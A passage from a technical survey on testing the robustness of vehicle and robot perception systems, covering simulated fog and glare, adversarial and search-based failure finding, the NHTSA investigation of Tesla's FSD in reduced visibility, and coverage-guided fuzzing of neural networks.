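where s is the distance in focus, d is the distance of the point and k depends on the lens. With the focus at 20 metres, the disc is 0.15k wide for an object at 5 metres and 0.04k for one at 100 metres. The nearer object is blurred almost four times as much, and a pedestrian at 20 metres stays sharp. Applying the same blur to the whole image would get all three wrong.

Glare, however, comes from bright light scattering inside the lens, and it brightens the image regardless of how far away the objects are. Pixel values can't exceed 255. If two surfaces have brightness 100 and 140, glare that adds 130 raises them to 230 and 255, which cuts the contrast from 40 to 25. Glare that adds 160 raises both to 255 and leaves no contrast. A real camera may shorten its exposure in response, so a tester who only brightens a finished image can exaggerate the glare.

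### Person detectors in simulated haze

Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, tested several person detectors on images with haze and defocus simulated from stereo data. They also applied common image changes that don't require depth data. Both kinds of change sometimes made performance collapse, even when barely perceptible.

If haze lowers the detector's confidence score for a person below the threshold, the tester can lower the threshold until the detector reports her again, but this also produces more false positives. Pezzementi and colleagues use the number of false positives per image at the new threshold to measure how much harder it has become to detect her. For a detector called MS-CNN, they show images in which moderate blur or haze raised this number by three to five orders of magnitude.

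Suppose a vehicle's detector could originally find the person with one false positive per 10,000 images, which at ten frames a second is one false alarm about every 17 minutes. A thousandfold increase would bring one false alarm every second, and a 100,000-fold increase would bring 100 every second. No vehicle could drive with that many false alarms, so in practice the detector would be set to produce fewer and would miss the person. But these figures come from the images with the largest changes for one detector, so they don't describe its average performance, and detectors have changed a great deal since 2018.

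Pezzementi and colleagues also found that they could sometimes predict, without using depth, how robust a detector would be to the depth-based changes. This should work best when the people in the images are all at similar distances, because real haze then fades them by nearly the same factor. It should work less well for a street with people at 10 and 100 metres. A team that has stereo data for only some of its recordings could run tests with and without depth on those recordings. If both tests rank the detectors in the same order, the team could use the simpler one, without depth, on the rest.

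### Fog in a lidar point cloud

Fog weakens a laser pulse on the way out and its echo on the way back. In a simple model, a point at distance d remains with probability exp(−a × d), where a sets how dense the fog is for the lidar. The table uses a = 0.02 per metre and a pedestrian who returns 400 points at 10 metres. The pedestrian returns fewer points at greater distances even in clear air, because the beams spread out.

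| Distance | Points in clear air | Chance that a point survives | Expected points in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 400 | 82% | 328 |
| 50 m | 16 | 37% | 6 |
| 100 m | 4 | 14% | 0.5 |

At 100 metres, there is a 56% chance that all four points disappear, assuming each is lost independently. Deleting the same share of points at every distance would remove too many points from the near pedestrian and too few from the distant one.

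Droplets close to the sensor also reflect some of the light, which can create points where there is no solid object. The tester adds these false returns within a few metres of the lidar. If the sensor records only the strongest echo of each pulse, a false return should replace the real point behind it. The tester should count lost and false points separately, because lost points can hide a pedestrian, while a cluster of false points can make the car brake unnecessarily.

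Deleting echoes at random is a simplification, because real lidar tends to lose the weakest echoes first. A dark coat can therefore disappear before a reflective number plate at the same distance does. A more physically realistic simulation weakens each echo according to its distance and deletes those that fall below the sensor's detection limit.

The lidar setting a and the camera setting b are also not interchangeable, because the sensors use different light and lidar light crosses the fog twice. To test a system that combines the two sensors, the tester has to choose values of a and b that represent the same fog. Otherwise the camera images may show a visibility of 50 metres while the lidar data look almost clear, and the test would measure how the system handles conflicting sensor data instead of how it handles fog.

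### Changing the weather with diffusion models

Diffusion models can follow a text instruction to wet the road in an image, cover lane markings with snow or take the leaves off the trees. Formulas for haze make none of these changes. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used diffusion models to change conditions such as the weather and season in images from a driving simulator. It also used segmentation to check automatically whether an edited image still showed the same scene.

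That check is necessary because, as with edits to single objects, the diffusion model may bend the edge of the road or turn a distant cyclist into a snow-covered bush. The haze formula avoids this problem, and its setting has a physical meaning, whereas "heavy fog" in a text instruction has no fixed visibility. In video, the diffusion model also has to keep the snow in the same places across frames, because flicker may disturb the tracker. The control that Yin and colleagues used for colour and material also works here if the scene is redrawn in its original weather.

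The haze formula is better for finding how dense fog has to be before a detector fails, while a diffusion model is more useful for finding out whether a system depends on a visual cue that weather can hide, such as a kerb.

### Finding the strength at which a detector first fails

Most corruption benchmarks use a few fixed severity levels. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, instead raise the strength of an effect from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5% and record the strength at which the detector first fails on each image. They call this strength the first failure coefficient and average it over all images, so a higher average means a more robust detector.

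The test fails if the detected class changes or the new box overlaps the original too little. This is a metamorphic relation and, like others of its kind, it can't catch objects that the detector misses both before and after the alteration.

Pettersen and Zhu tested four detectors on 60 dashcam images and 40 COCO photographs, using the image-processing library Automold to simulate seven weather and lighting effects. Faster R-CNN had the highest overall average at 71.9%, and Detectron2 had the lowest at 39.6%. The table compares two generations of the YOLO detector.

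| Effect | YOLOv5s: average first failure (%) | YOLOv11s: average first failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 59.0 | 61.1 |
| Rain | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Snow | 19.3 | 15.1 |
| Shadow | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| Sun flare | 50.4 | 52.7 |
| Brightening | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| Darkening | 88.5 | 90.5 |
| Overall | 43.0 | 43.5 |

The newer version is hardly more robust than the older one, and slightly worse in snow and shadow. With 100 images, differences of one or two points are too small to mean much.

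Faster R-CNN first failed at an average fog strength of 70%, which Pettersen and Zhu interpret as a limit above which relying on the detector is dangerous. Relying on it in lighter fog can still be dangerous, because the average can hide early failures. If half the images first fail at 40% and the other half at 100%, the average is also 70%, but the detector will have failed in half the scenes before the fog reaches that limit. Pettersen and Zhu recognise part of this problem and suggest considering the standard deviation, which exceeded 30 points in two cases, alongside the average. A safer limit would be the fog strength at which only 1% or 5% of images have failed, although estimating it would take far more than 100 images.

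Another weakness is that they compared only the best-recognised object in each image. If that object is a parked van, the detector can miss every pedestrian in the scene and still pass the test. They acknowledge this limitation and propose extending the method to several objects.

Testing 40 steps per image is slow. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the remaining range, would need about six. But it works only if a detector that fails at one strength also fails at every higher one, and Pettersen and Zhu don't know whether this is true. It may not be, because Vassilev and colleagues saw confidence dip as their car approached a stop sign, which shows that detection doesn't always change steadily with difficulty.

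### Comparing simulated and recorded weather

Pettersen and Zhu's results show how flaws in simulated weather can distort a test. In simulated snow, the confidence of all four detectors fell sharply as the strength rose from 0 to 2.5%, then gradually recovered. In rain, it dropped abruptly at about 40% and 60%. Pettersen and Zhu attribute these changes to the simulation because all the detectors reacted at the same strengths. The low scores for snow may therefore reflect Automold's first step more than the detectors' ability to handle snow. Darkening caused few failures until the image was almost black, but the simulation included no headlights.

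The percentages also don't correspond to measured weather. Pettersen and Zhu say that fog strength would have to be matched to visibility, and rain strength to millimetres per hour, before the limits could be used in practice. Until then, an operator can't use a result of 70% to decide when to take a car off the road.

Besides matching the visibility, the tester needs to run the same detector on simulated fog and on recorded fog of the same density. If the detector finds 90% of pedestrians in clear weather, 70% in simulated fog and 60% in recorded fog, the simulation has reproduced 20 of the 30 percentage points lost in real fog. The results also have to be compared by distance and type of object, because matching totals would be misleading if the detector missed nearby pedestrians in the simulation and distant ones in real fog.

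A detector's recall can differ between real and simulated fog solely because the recordings are labelled differently. Suppose a street has 100 pedestrians, and people labelling a recording made in real fog can see only 70 of them. If the detector finds 56 of those 70, its recall is 80%. Simulated fog added to a clear recording keeps all 100 labels, so the same 56 detections give a recall of 56%. The tester should therefore compare only pedestrians whose positions are known in both cases.

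Foggy days also differ from clear ones in what people wear and whether drivers turn on their lights. Recording dummies at known distances on a test track, from the same position in clear air and in fog, avoids most of these differences. This method covers few kinds of scene, but a simulation that fails the comparison is unlikely to do better on a busy street.

### The US investigation of Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating crashes in reduced visibility involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD observes the road with cameras alone, and the driver has to supervise it. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis,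 a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

The suspected defect is in the software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA's concerns included glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, but its own analysis indicated that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

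A haze test could check for this kind of failure by gradually increasing b and recording when the system loses the vehicle ahead and when it warns the driver. If the system loses a car 50 metres ahead once visibility falls to 60 metres but gives no warning until visibility falls to 43 metres, both the system and the driver may miss the danger between those two levels. Glare needs a separate test because the haze formula doesn't describe it.

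NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, asks for similar measurements. Its 24 requests include the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility or fog density where Tesla knows it. NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

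Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA gave it until 23 September to answer request 16. That request covers changes meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and any resulting increase in missed detections. NHTSA has not published a conclusion to the investigation, which Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described as still under way in October.

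## Searching for the most harmful degradation

Suppose a detector loses a pedestrian under 0.1% of all combinations of fog, blur and glare. A tester who tries 1,000 combinations at random has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of missing every failure, and needs about 3,000 tests to cut that chance to 5%. Unlike random sampling, a search uses the result of each test to choose the next one. If thicker fog lowers the pedestrian's confidence score from 0.9 to 0.7, the search tries even thicker fog, although the detector hasn't failed yet.

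### The search as a maximisation

The tester looks for the mutation m that maximises

L(f(m(x)), y), with m in the allowed set S.

Here x is the seed input, y the correct answer and f the model. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is, and training normally reduces it. The set S limits the search, for example by letting each pixel change by at most 4 of its 255 brightness levels. Without a limit, the search could return a black image.

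Practical searches only approximate the most harmful degradation. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) warns that they can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, and cites work showing that 18 proposed defences were weaker than first reported. A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, because it may have got stuck before reaching one.

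### Following the gradient

Software can calculate how much the loss would rise if any one pixel became slightly brighter, because a neural network is a chain of differentiable calculations. These slopes together form the gradient. The standard method, projected gradient descent, uses them as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient for the current image.
2. Change each pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
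3. Bring any pixel that has passed its limit back to the limit.
4. Repeat until the model fails or the steps run out.

Searching is so effective because the effects of many tiny changes add up. Suppose a detector's score for a pedestrian depends on 10,000 pixels, and changing any one of them by one brightness level raises or lowers the score by 0.001. If the search moves every pixel one level in the harmful direction, the score falls by 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. A detector can therefore tolerate visible random noise and still fail after an imperceptible change found by search.

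The gradient method requires access to the model's internals, and it doesn't suit every kind of change. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) found that it was less effective at finding harmful rotations and shifts than trying ten random settings and keeping the most harmful one.

### Searches that need only the output

A tester who can't see inside a supplier's detector can still alter its input and observe its output. The simplest approach is to try every point on a grid of settings. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) found that, with only three settings to vary for rotation and shift, a grid revealed the most failures. Vassilev and colleagues also used a grid for their 972 stop-sign scenarios, combining three levels of each of five weather and sun settings with four kinds of obstruction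 or alteration (3⁵ × 4).

Testing every combination of seven settings with ten levels each would take 10 million tests. An evolutionary search instead keeps the most harmful candidates, combines and alters them, and tests the results. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to choose a sequence of changes that earns a high reward. Coverage-guided tools favour inputs that activate new parts of a network.

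### Changing pixels or changing the weather

The set of allowed degradations also determines how to interpret a failure. A search that varies only fog density and blur width finds failures under conditions that an engineer can describe. One that can change every pixel separately has millions of settings and may find a pattern that no camera would ever record.

Some searches fall between these extremes. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, optimised the pattern of simulated fog and the brightness and direction of snowflakes. In their examples, light optimised snow exposed errors better than heavy random snow. They also found that models trained to resist small pixel changes could remain vulnerable to other changes, so a pixel search can't replace a weather search. *Distracting Downpour* (2023) adjusted the positions, colours and transparency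 of thousands of particles to disturb software that estimates motion between two frames, and found that adjusting the positions did the most harm.

These images look like bad weather, but the positions of real snowflakes don't depend on a model's weaknesses. A developer who needs a visibility limit for a vehicle will learn more from searching over density alone.

### Likely failures in rain

In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki, Itkina and colleagues searched for failures that were also likely to occur. They modified a method called adaptive stress testing, which researchers first used on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) had extended the method to cars. It is still in use, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it as a way to test ships.

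The agent controls simulated rain in a lidar recording. At each step it picks a rain rate and a random seed, the number that determines which points the rain removes, shifts or adds. The perception system then detects and tracks the surrounding vehicles and predicts their paths. The agent receives

- log p for each step without a failure, where p is the probability of that step's disturbance;
- 0 when the system fails;
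- a large penalty if the recording ends without a failure.

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so less probable disturbances reduce the agent's reward more. Two steps with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 reduce it by 3.0, while two steps with probabilities of 0.1 each reduce it by 4.6. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the agent does best by reaching a failure through the most probable sequence. Without the penalty for not reaching a failure, the agent could choose only common disturbances and never cause one.

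In a small demonstration, the agent could delete points only from one turning car, and each point had a 10% chance of disappearing. It found that deleting 15 points in a single sweep turned the car's estimated heading by almost 180 degrees. The system then predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. A direct attack on the detector, which deletes the points that most affect its output, removed 112 points and prevented the detector from finding the car.

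"Most likely" here refers to the single most probable outcome. If a car has 100 points and ten disappear on average, the most probable single outcome is still that none disappear. The reward therefore favours the smallest disturbance that causes a failure over a typical one, and the probability of that one sequence doesn't measure how often the system fails.

Delecki and colleagues then ran the search on 123 clear-weather recordings from nuScenes, a driving dataset. A tracking failure meant losing a vehicle or misplacing it by more than 2 metres. A prediction failure meant that the system's five most confident paths all ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. They ignored failures that also occurred without rain. The table gives the percentage of recordings in which each method found a failure within 2,000 iterations.

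| Simulated rain | Failures counted | Agent (%) | Random search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 mm/h | Tracking and prediction | 51.2 | 25.1 |
| 5–15 mm/h | Tracking and prediction | 31.7 | 22.1 |
| 5–15 mm/h | Prediction only | 29.3 | 21.9 |

The agent's advantage over random search is clear in heavy rain but modest in lighter rain, at about 39 recordings against 27. The agent took 90 minutes per recording and random search took 60, so random search could have run 50% more tests in the same time. The direct attack found failures in 69.1% of recordings, but it did so through deletions that rain is unlikely to cause, and it found no prediction failures.

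In one recording, the test vehicle was waiting at a traffic light when the car to its left started driving straight ahead. With the simulated rain, the system predicted that the car would turn right into the test vehicle's lane, an error that could make a vehicle brake hard for no reason.

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) notes that failure searches tend to converge on a single failure mode. To find other modes, a tester can restart the search from different points or exclude failures similar to those already found.

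### Small patches that hide a screw

PROBE, the tool presented in *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, tests the detectors a robot uses to find the screws in a used laptop. It adds a soft-edged coloured patch to the image near the labelled objects. Seven numbers describe the patch: two for its position, one each for its radius and softness, and three for the change in red, green and blue. No colour value can change by more than 48 of 255 levels.

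The search tries to lower the detector's confidence in the correct objects, make its boxes less accurate, and keep the patch small and faint. These objectives conflict because a stronger patch usually does more harm. The evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II therefore looks for a set of compromises in which any patch that is worse than another on one objective is better on a different one. Each run evolves 40 patches per image over 500 generations, for 20,000 evaluations. Random search used the same number of evaluations.

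| Detector's training images | PROBE: patches causing failure (%) | Random search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3 | 9.9 |
| Screws and non-screw objects | 23.3 | 6.4 |
| Extended with screw fixtures | 10.4 | 1.5 |

The percentages are shares of patches, not images, and PROBE is designed to keep some patches that are too faint to cause a failure. These percentages therefore aren't failure rates for normal use, and the types of failure are more informative. The first two detectors mostly mislabeled objects, while the third mostly misplaced its bounding boxes, which could send a robot's screwdriver to the wrong spot. The study didn't test the effect on a working robot.

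The images for this comparison came from the detectors' own training data. On 25 separate images, PROBE's failure rates rose to 42.9%, 37.3% and 15.2%. The sample is small, but the increase suggests that testing on training images makes a detector look more robust than it is.

The results on the separate images also show why a developer has to repeat the search for each new version. The third detector failed on 15.2% of the patches that PROBE had found for it, but on at most 2.4% of those found for the other two. Old failures are easy to reuse as a regression test, but passing that test gives little evidence about failures specific to the new model.

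### A change in one place and an error in another

PROBE places its patches near the objects they are meant to hide. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2020), Nakka and Salzmann tested whether changes elsewhere in the image could also hide objects. They used gradients to alter only static parts of street scenes, such as roads and buildings, and tried to make segmentation networks label vehicles and other moving objects as the nearest background. They then repeated the search while keeping every altered pixel at least a given distance from these objects. The table shows the percentage of target pixels that were given the false label in images 1,024 pixels wide.

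| Network | Score on clean images (mean IoU) | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 0.66 | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN | 0.64 | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | 0.67 | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | 0.73 | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| PSANet | 0.72 | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |

FCN labels each pixel mainly from its immediate surroundings. The other networks combine information from a wider area, so a change on a distant wall can alter their internal representation of a car. Shetty and colleagues found a similar dependence on context in their object-removal tests.

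Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to these attacks. Their results more strongly suggest that the use of context makes networks vulnerable, because DANet is hardly more accurate than FCN but much more vulnerable, and DRN is less accurate than FCN but still more vulnerable.

The search could change any pixel by up to half the full brightness range, although it stopped once 90% of the target pixels had the false label. Nakka and Salzmann suggest that a sticker on a building could have the same effect, but they altered digital images and knew each network's internal weights.

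Other researchers have made physical patches, printed patterns designed to mislead a model through its camera. Making a patch is harder than altering a file because the patch has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. Patches are made by attackers, so testing against them belongs more to security testing than to testing for bad weather.

### Nature does not choose the worst case

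The main objection to searched degradation is that fog and dirt aren't chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* argues that tiny changes often don't represent what real attackers would do either. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. The wind can also knock it down, so a self-driving car has to handle a missing sign safely.

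Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the best reply. They show that worst-case failures and failures in random noise are closely related. For a linear model, the distance from an image to its nearest failure is

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where σ is the strength of the noise at each pixel, μ is the failure rate in that noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. Distance here is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% failure rate, the nearest failure is at a distance of 0.23. In a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, typical noise of this strength moves the image by 5.54, over 20 times as far. A tiny harmful change is therefore what one should expect from a model that fails on 1% of noisy images.

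The image classifiers that Ford and colleagues tested roughly followed this relationship. By the same formula, a failure rate of one in a million would put the nearest failure at about 0.48, only twice as far away. So searching for the nearest failure can reveal differences in reliability that would take millions of random tests to measure. But the relationship concerns independent noise at every pixel, and a tester can't assume it holds for fog or a failed laser.

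A worst-case result bounds risk if a mathematical proof or an exhaustive check has ruled out every failure in the allowed set. Suppose such a check shows that haze never makes a detector fail when visibility is above 50 metres, and visibility is lower than that for 1% of driving time. Haze can then cause failures for at most 1% of driving time, no matter how often each denser level of haze occurs. The bound applies only to the scenes and effects that the check covered.

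When a worst-case search finds a failure, it does not show how common failures are. A detector that fails at one setting in a million and one that fails at one in ten would both fail the test. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the total probability of failure as separate tasks. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) addresses all three with one method. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a related measure, the share of random changes that leave a model's output the same.

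Any such probability depends on how often each condition occurs in practice, which is usually the hardest thing to find out. The severity levels in *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in aerial rescue images, aren't fitted to field measurements, and neither is the simulated fog that Pettersen and Zhu used. Random samples from *AegisBench* therefore don't give a failure rate for actual rescues.

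A tester can still sample around a failure found by search to see whether it is isolated. If a detector loses a pedestrian at 80 metres visibility with slight blur, the tester can run 1,000 tests at 70 to 90 metres visibility with similar blur. A defect that appears in 400 of these tests needs fixing before one that appears in only one of 1,000 tests around another failure, provided the two sets of conditions are about equally common and the errors equally dangerous.

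## Fuzzing perception software and models

When an altered input makes the system do something it hasn't done before, a fuzzer keeps that input and alters it again, even if the system is no closer to failing. By contrast, a search that keeps lowering a detector's confidence can get stuck when no small change lowers it further. Programmers used fuzzing to find crashes in ordinary software long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

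### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer starts with a queue of seed inputs and proceeds as follows:

1. Pick an input from the queue.
2. Mutate it, for example by darkening or blurring an image.
3. Run the system under test on the result.
4. Check the output with the oracle, and save the input as a failure if the output is wrong.
5. If the output is correct and the system did something new, add the input to the queue.
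6. Repeat until the time runs out.

In ordinary software, "new" usually means that the input ran a line or branch of code that no earlier input had run. This doesn't work for a neural network, which runs almost the same code on every image. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input ran all the code of most of the networks they tested, but activated less than 10% of the neurons. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and its output for a particular input is its activation. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed a new measure:

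neuron coverage = (neurons with an activation above a threshold t for at least one test input) ÷ (all neurons).

The table follows the street image with the pedestrian through three rounds, for a layer of four neurons and a threshold of 0.5.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Coverage so far | Pedestrian found? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 50% | Yes | Starting point |
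| Round 1: darkened | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 75% | Yes | Keep |
| Round 2: darkened, noise added | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 75% | Yes | Discard |
| Round 3: darkened, blurred | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% | No | Save as failure |

Darkening the image activates neuron 2 for the first time, so the fuzzer keeps the darkened image. Adding noise activates nothing new. Blurring the darkened image then makes the detector miss the pedestrian, although this adds no coverage. Blur alone might not have caused the miss, and the fuzzer tried the combination because it had kept the darkened image.

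The threshold strongly affects coverage. At 0.15, the noisy image would have activated neuron 4, and the fuzzer would have kept the image. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested unaltered images on eight networks and found average coverage of 86% at a threshold of 0 but only 1.2% at 0.75. Coverage can also saturate quickly. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100%. After that, hardly any input counts as new, so the fuzzer gets little feedback from coverage.

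Finer measures delay this. K-multisection coverage divides the range of each neuron's activations on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. If neuron 1 ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 4, the first three images in the table put its activation in the top section, but the blurred one reaches a second section. Boundary coverage counts activations outside the training range. Surprise coverage measures how unusual a layer's activations, taken together, are compared with those from the training data.

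### DeepXplore, DeepTest, TensorFuzz and DeepHunter

DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage and combined it with differential testing. It takes several networks trained for the same task and picks one to push towards a different answer. With three networks, it uses the gradient to find an image x that maximises

F₂(x) + F₃(x) − λ₁ × F₁(x) + λ₂ × a(x).

Here F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the networks' confidence in the original class, a is the activation of a neuron that no test has activated yet, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the goals. The tool can restrict the changes to brightness, a single rectangle or several small black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens. On a laptop, the tool found an input that exposed an error in about a second on average. In one example, a driving network correctly steered left, but turned right into a guard rail when the image was slightly darker.

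DeepTest (2018) removed the need for several networks by using metamorphic relations. It applied transformations such as shifts and rotations to road images and checked whether a network's steering angle changed more than it should. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepTest's method as a greedy search, which keeps adding transformations that raise neuron coverage.

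TensorFuzz applied the coverage-guided loop, with its growing queue, to neural networks. It counts an input as new if its activations are far enough from those of every earlier input. DeepHunter uses the finer coverage measures as feedback and combines changes in brightness, blur and noise with rotation and scaling. It discards images that differ too much from the original and is more likely to pick inputs it has mutated less often.

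### Does higher coverage find more failures?

DeepXplore searches for inputs that both raise neuron coverage and make networks disagree, so its results don't show that coverage itself helps find failures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raised this objection to early coverage results in general, arguing that the failures more likely came from searching for input changes that cause errors than from high coverage.

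Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether neuron coverage correlates with the share of test images that cause errors. They added a term that raises coverage to two gradient-based searches for failures, varied its weight, and generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for six classifiers and two driving networks. Of the 64 combinations of network, search method and threshold, only two showed a strong positive correlation, while 33 showed a negative one. The average share of images that caused errors fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% at its highest weight.

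Raising neuron coverage also distorted the tests. In one experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 images of each handwritten digit and raised coverage by about 40%. The classifier then labelled 45% of the images as "8", a digit that tends to activate many neurons. They also found that DeepXplore and DeepTest had turned many street scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer.

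Some of the drop in errors was predictable, because a search that must also activate neurons has less freedom to cause errors. The experiment shows that neuron coverage is a poor goal for a search, but it is weaker evidence against a fuzzer that mutates images at random and uses coverage only to decide which ones to keep. Harel-Canada and colleagues object to using neuron coverage blindly as a guide, but they don't call it useless.

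A better defence of coverage-guided fuzzers is that they find different failures from those found by gradient searches. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found that models trained on failures from gradient searches still failed on coverage-guided tests, and vice versa. But the coverage-guided tools also made larger and more visible changes, which alone could explain the difference.

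Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with nine models and confirmed that gradient searches find more failures. The difference between the two kinds of failure remained even when they limited DeepHunter to changes in pixel values, without rotation or blur. They also retrained models separately on tests that raised coverage and tests that didn't, and found no significant difference in the quality of the resulting models. This is the most direct evidence against the rule of keeping whatever raises coverage, although it concerns the tests' value for training rather than how many failures a fuzzer finds.

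The comparison with ordinary software is also flawed, because a neuron below an arbitrary threshold isn't a gap comparable to a line of code that no test has run. Four neurons have 16 on-off patterns, but a single image that activates all four gives 100% coverage. In an example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs. One picture with both covers the two neurons, so the network may never be tested with a stop sign on an empty road. Low coverage can be a sign that the tests are too similar, but high coverage is not evidence that a detector is safe.

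### What coverage guidance costs

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven coverage measures and three ways of choosing seeds on four image datasets, a total of 84 configurations. Each configuration ran for 15,000 iterations, starting with correctly classified images and applying changes such as fog, rain, blur and altered brightness. The table shows four of the measures. Its coverage columns are for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

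| Measure used as feedback | Average time per run (hours) | Neuron coverage reached (%) | K-multisection coverage reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 18.6 | 63.1 | 74.9 |
| K-multisection coverage | 52.5 | 63.7 | 75.8 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 2.5 | 65.6 | 78.9 |
| Class dispersion | 2.1 | 66.2 | 79.8 |

Class dispersion treats an image as new if its final-layer activations are further from its class average than those of the image it came from. This requires one distance calculation per image, whereas k-multisection coverage tracked 1,500 sections per neuron. On CIFAR-100, k-multisection coverage took six and a half days and class dispersion took about two hours.

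Guiding the fuzzer with measures that need less computation did not reduce coverage. Fuzzing guided by class dispersion reached higher neuron coverage than fuzzing guided by neuron coverage. Vekariya and colleagues calculated coverage on the failing images from each run, so differences in the number of failures may explain part of this result. The failures were about equally useful for retraining, whichever measure guided the fuzzer.

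The choice of seeds made more difference. TensorFuzz picks each seed at random from the five latest additions to the queue and one entry drawn from anywhere in it. It therefore keeps mutating descendants of the same few images, and on average only 7% of the original images led to a failure. DeepHunter's method raised this to 65%. Vekariya and colleagues reached 78% by skipping an original image once the fuzzer had mutated it and its descendants about 100 times. On photographs of house numbers, however, their method gained less than a percentage point over DeepHunter's.

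Every configuration used some form of coverage, so the study can't show whether a fuzzer without coverage guidance would do worse. A developer should run that comparison with the same seeds, mutations and computing time before adopting coverage guidance. The study also tested only image classifiers, and Vekariya and colleagues say that segmentation and 3D object detection will need new ways to calculate the measures that require less computation.

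Newer measures can have basic problems too. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) reviews one called neural coverage. According to Vekariya and colleagues, the paper found that the measure's value can depend on the order of the test images and need not rise steadily as tests are added. This makes it unreliable for detecting new behaviour during fuzzing.

Raw failure counts are a poor way to compare fuzzers. The CIFAR-100 runs started from 7,400 correctly classified images and produced 923,289 failing ones, or about 125 per seed. Many of these probably share a cause. In ordinary software, a tester can group crashes by the line of code where they occur, but neural networks have no equivalent, and Vekariya and colleagues leave classifying faults to future work. Counting the seeds that led to a failure and the kinds of object the detector missed gives a better idea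 of what a fuzzer has found.

### Semantic fuzzing

A fuzzer that changes only brightness or blur never tests a new arrangement of traffic. Semantic fuzzing, which Woodlief and colleagues proposed in 2022, moves or swaps labelled objects. The fuzzer starts with an image and its hand-drawn labels, and applies every change to both. If it moves a cyclist 100 pixels to the left, it moves the cyclist's label by the same distance. If it replaces a van with a lorry from another labelled image, it copies the lorry's label too.

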